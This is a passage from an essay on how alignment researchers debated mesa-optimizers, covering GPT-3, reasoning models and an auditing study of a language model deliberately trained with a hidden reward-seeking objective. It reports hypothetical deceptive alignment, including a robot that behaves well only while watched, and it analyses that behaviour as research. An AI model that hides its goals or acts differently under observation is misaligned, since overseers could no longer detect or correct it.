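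Hubinger and Filan also discussed a point similar to Vendrov's about running time. Hubinger agreed that a search needs a deep network, because it has to generate possibilities and then refine them in later layers, and that a preference for shallow networks would make search less likely. Filan wondered whether this would help with safety, since a lookup table could contain everything a dangerous optimizer would do and would run faster. Hubinger replied that training is very unlikely to find such a table, because the table would have to list the right output even for situations that never came up in training. He expected developers to keep choosing methods that favour simple functions, and thought more computation, in training or when the model runs, made mesa-optimizers more likely.

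While discussing how a network might divide into parts, Hubinger sounded confident about the eventual outcome: "I think you will get search". But he had begun that part of the conversation by warning that "we just have no idea what we're talking about".

Hubinger's advice about safer designs was similarly mixed. One proposal, which he credited to the researcher Chris Olah, was to train a pure predictor, use interpretability tools to read out what it had learned, and let people act on that knowledge. Hubinger thought the idea was worth pursuing, partly because a predictor is less likely than a reinforcement learning agent to become a mesa-optimizer. But one of the problems he listed with the plan was that the predictor might become one anyway.

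He kept both parts of this view. In 2022 he guessed that pretrained language models after GPT-3 wouldn't be deceptive, and in "Conditioning Predictive Models" (2023) he and his co-authors wrote that any competent predictor would be a mesa-optimizer "in some capacity".

### Scott Alexander's account for a general audience

Many people outside the forums learned the term from Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), in which the blogger Scott Alexander set out to explain a meme that Yudkowsky had retweeted. Alexander wrote that, as far as anyone knew, no full mesa-optimizer existed yet. A program that tells dogs from cats isn't one, because it carries out learned responses and makes no plans. He called AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, "kind of a mesa-optimizer", though not a very scary one, since its objective is to win at Go and its programmers wrote that in. (They also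 wrote its tree search by hand. In the 2019 definition the training process has to find the optimizer, so AlphaGo's search wouldn't qualify.)

Alexander expected real mesa-optimizers to appear eventually. He benefits from considering his options and choosing the best, and he assumed his readers did too, so he would be surprised if planning weren't an effective design for an AI. If it is, gradient descent should find it sooner or later. This is a reasonable argument about AI in general, but it leaves out how much computation planning takes, which was the main point of Vendrov's post four months later. It also doesn't distinguish a system that acts in the world from one that predicts the next word of a document.

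Alexander was less reassured by myopic training than some people who had discussed GPT. He gave the example of a strawberry-picking robot that has actually learned to throw red things at bright lights. Even if its trainers graded only its first hour of work, he thought the robot might still think about the following week, put strawberries in the bucket while anyone was watching, and go back to the lights afterwards. He pointed out that evolution can't reward people for what happens long after their deaths, yet they build for posterity, presumably because they can apply their general planning ability to the distant future.

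The comparison with human evolution shows that a short training horizon doesn't guarantee a short-sighted model. It is weaker as a prediction about GPT-3, because evolution favored long-range planning in humans, who needed it to survive and raise children, whereas next-token training scores each prediction against text that is already fixed.

### Changes of mind

Demski's overall expectations changed most clearly. The 2020 discussion moved him towards expecting inner alignment problems, because he began to think mesa-optimization would increase gradually as models grew. But he remained undecided about GPT-3 itself.

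Other people mostly conceded particular arguments but kept their conclusions. Vendrov conceded a point about problem relaxation, Shah one about systems that pass subgoals to a search routine, and Mikulik one about whether text prediction can require learning within a single step.

A commenter under Maxwell's post asked why better performance should be enough for gradient descent to find lookahead. The commenter later thanked Maxwell for showing that the starting estimate was "still relatively high", and didn't expect further thought to change it much, because the answer depends on complicated details of training that nobody can easily know. This is probably the fairest summary of where the September 2020 discussion ended.

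Maxwell says on his profile page that he may pay up to $1,000 to anyone who changes his mind about something important. In an undated comment, he wrote that he often found Yudkowsky's arguments for AI risk shallow. Yudkowsky had said that a hypothetical planning program was only one line of code away from being dangerous. Maxwell compared this to saying that a loaded gun is one trigger pull away from killing someone, which doesn't explain which uses of a gun are deadly or why. He found arguments about mesa-optimizers much more persuasive because they describe a failure he could understand step by step, but he didn't estimate how likely that failure was.

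The doubts Krueger raised about lookahead in 2020 concerned a predictor that already has the right probabilities for the next word. His later work on the Sokoban agent doesn't contradict them, because that agent had to choose moves that affected what it could do next.

### Do reasoning models vindicate anyone?

In late 2024, the argument between Wentworth and Shah over retargeting a search came up again in the comments on a post by Wentworth about the state of the alignment field, where one commenter cited Shah's 2022 objection that search is inefficient compared with heuristics. By then OpenAI had released the first of its o-series, language models trained with reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before answering.

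Thane Ruthenis, who had taken part in the 2022 discussion of general-purpose search, later found it ironic that machine-learning researchers were now the ones who believed in an inefficient kind of search. They were excited about models that used huge amounts of computation to generate possible solutions and discard the bad ones. Wentworth's side had defended a more efficient kind, which uses constraints to narrow a problem down from the top.

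Shah stood by his earlier view. He had expected for years that the first powerful AIs would be expensive to run, and he thought it obvious that a model could get better results by thinking for longer. He saw "a world of difference" between such a model and a mesa-optimizer in the strong sense, which has an explicit goal that someone could replace to redirect its search. He seriously doubted that the first AIs to transform the world would have such a goal, and was uncertain about the superintelligent systems that might come later.

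Ruthenis replied that if these models generate many attempts and something then picks the best, you can redirect the whole process by changing the prompt or whatever does the picking. In that sense, a large share of AI's abilities might soon depend on a search that is very easy to retarget. Shah agreed about near-future systems but said this was nothing new, because you can redirect any chatbot by changing its prompt. If that kept working all the way to superintelligence, which he considered plausible, he would conclude that alignment had turned out not to be a problem. But Wentworth's proposal was meant for a world in which alignment is a problem, where a model might have a goal that differs from the one in its prompt.

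Ruthenis accepted that Shah already agreed that the 2022 argument had been about a more efficient kind of search, and thought they were no longer discussing anything decisive. He had also said that he expected many learned algorithms to be much messier than a neat search with a replaceable goal, a view fairly close to Shah's.

Shah has the stronger argument on the narrow question of mesa-optimizers. Suppose a reasoning model tries four ways to prove a theorem, writes them all down and keeps the one that works. That is search by any definition, but it happens in readable text, after reinforcement learning, and its goal comes from the user. It doesn't show whether next-token training had put a search process or a goal of the model's own inside the forward pass. Reasoning models are evidence against the broader claim that search takes too much computation to matter in capable AI, but Shah denied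 having made that claim.

In the same thread, Ruthenis described how a model might alternate between search and heuristics. It would explore a large tree of possible lines of reasoning, train to produce the successful line directly, and then repeat the process on harder problems. If this worked, each round would turn some of the previous round's search into something closer to a heuristic. He wasn't sure it would work, and thought the costs might instead grow exponentially. Another commenter expected costs to fall surprisingly fast, and also predicted that this kind of search would work well only on problems where answers are easy to check and training data is easy to get, such as mathematics and programming.

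### "Every LLM since GPT-3"

The question of definitions was still open in 2025. For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked teams who hadn't been told what it was to investigate. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, programs that stand in for human raters during training.

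In a LessWrong discussion of the work, one reader asked whether Anthropic's model was a mesa-optimizer, having thought that mesa-optimizers were "still basically theoretical". Another replied that every large language model since GPT-3 had been one, though only in a weak sense, because they all do the kind of learning that Brown and colleagues described in 2020. On this view, Anthropic's model might optimize somewhat more than a plain model writing sports news, and perhaps about as much as a model following strange and detailed instructions, except that Anthropic's model had memorized its instructions.

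The first reader accepted the point but said it still seemed surprising that the model appeared to have adopted reward as its goal when nobody had instructed it to maximize reward. A third participant didn't find this surprising, because a model trained on human writing has seen many examples of people pursuing rewards and can imitate them.

Hubinger's strict definition wouldn't settle the matter, because we can't tell from the model's behaviour whether it searches. The model is also poor evidence about pretraining. Its makers deliberately gave it a hidden objective through further training, whereas the worry in 2020 was that a mesa-objective would appear without anyone intending it.
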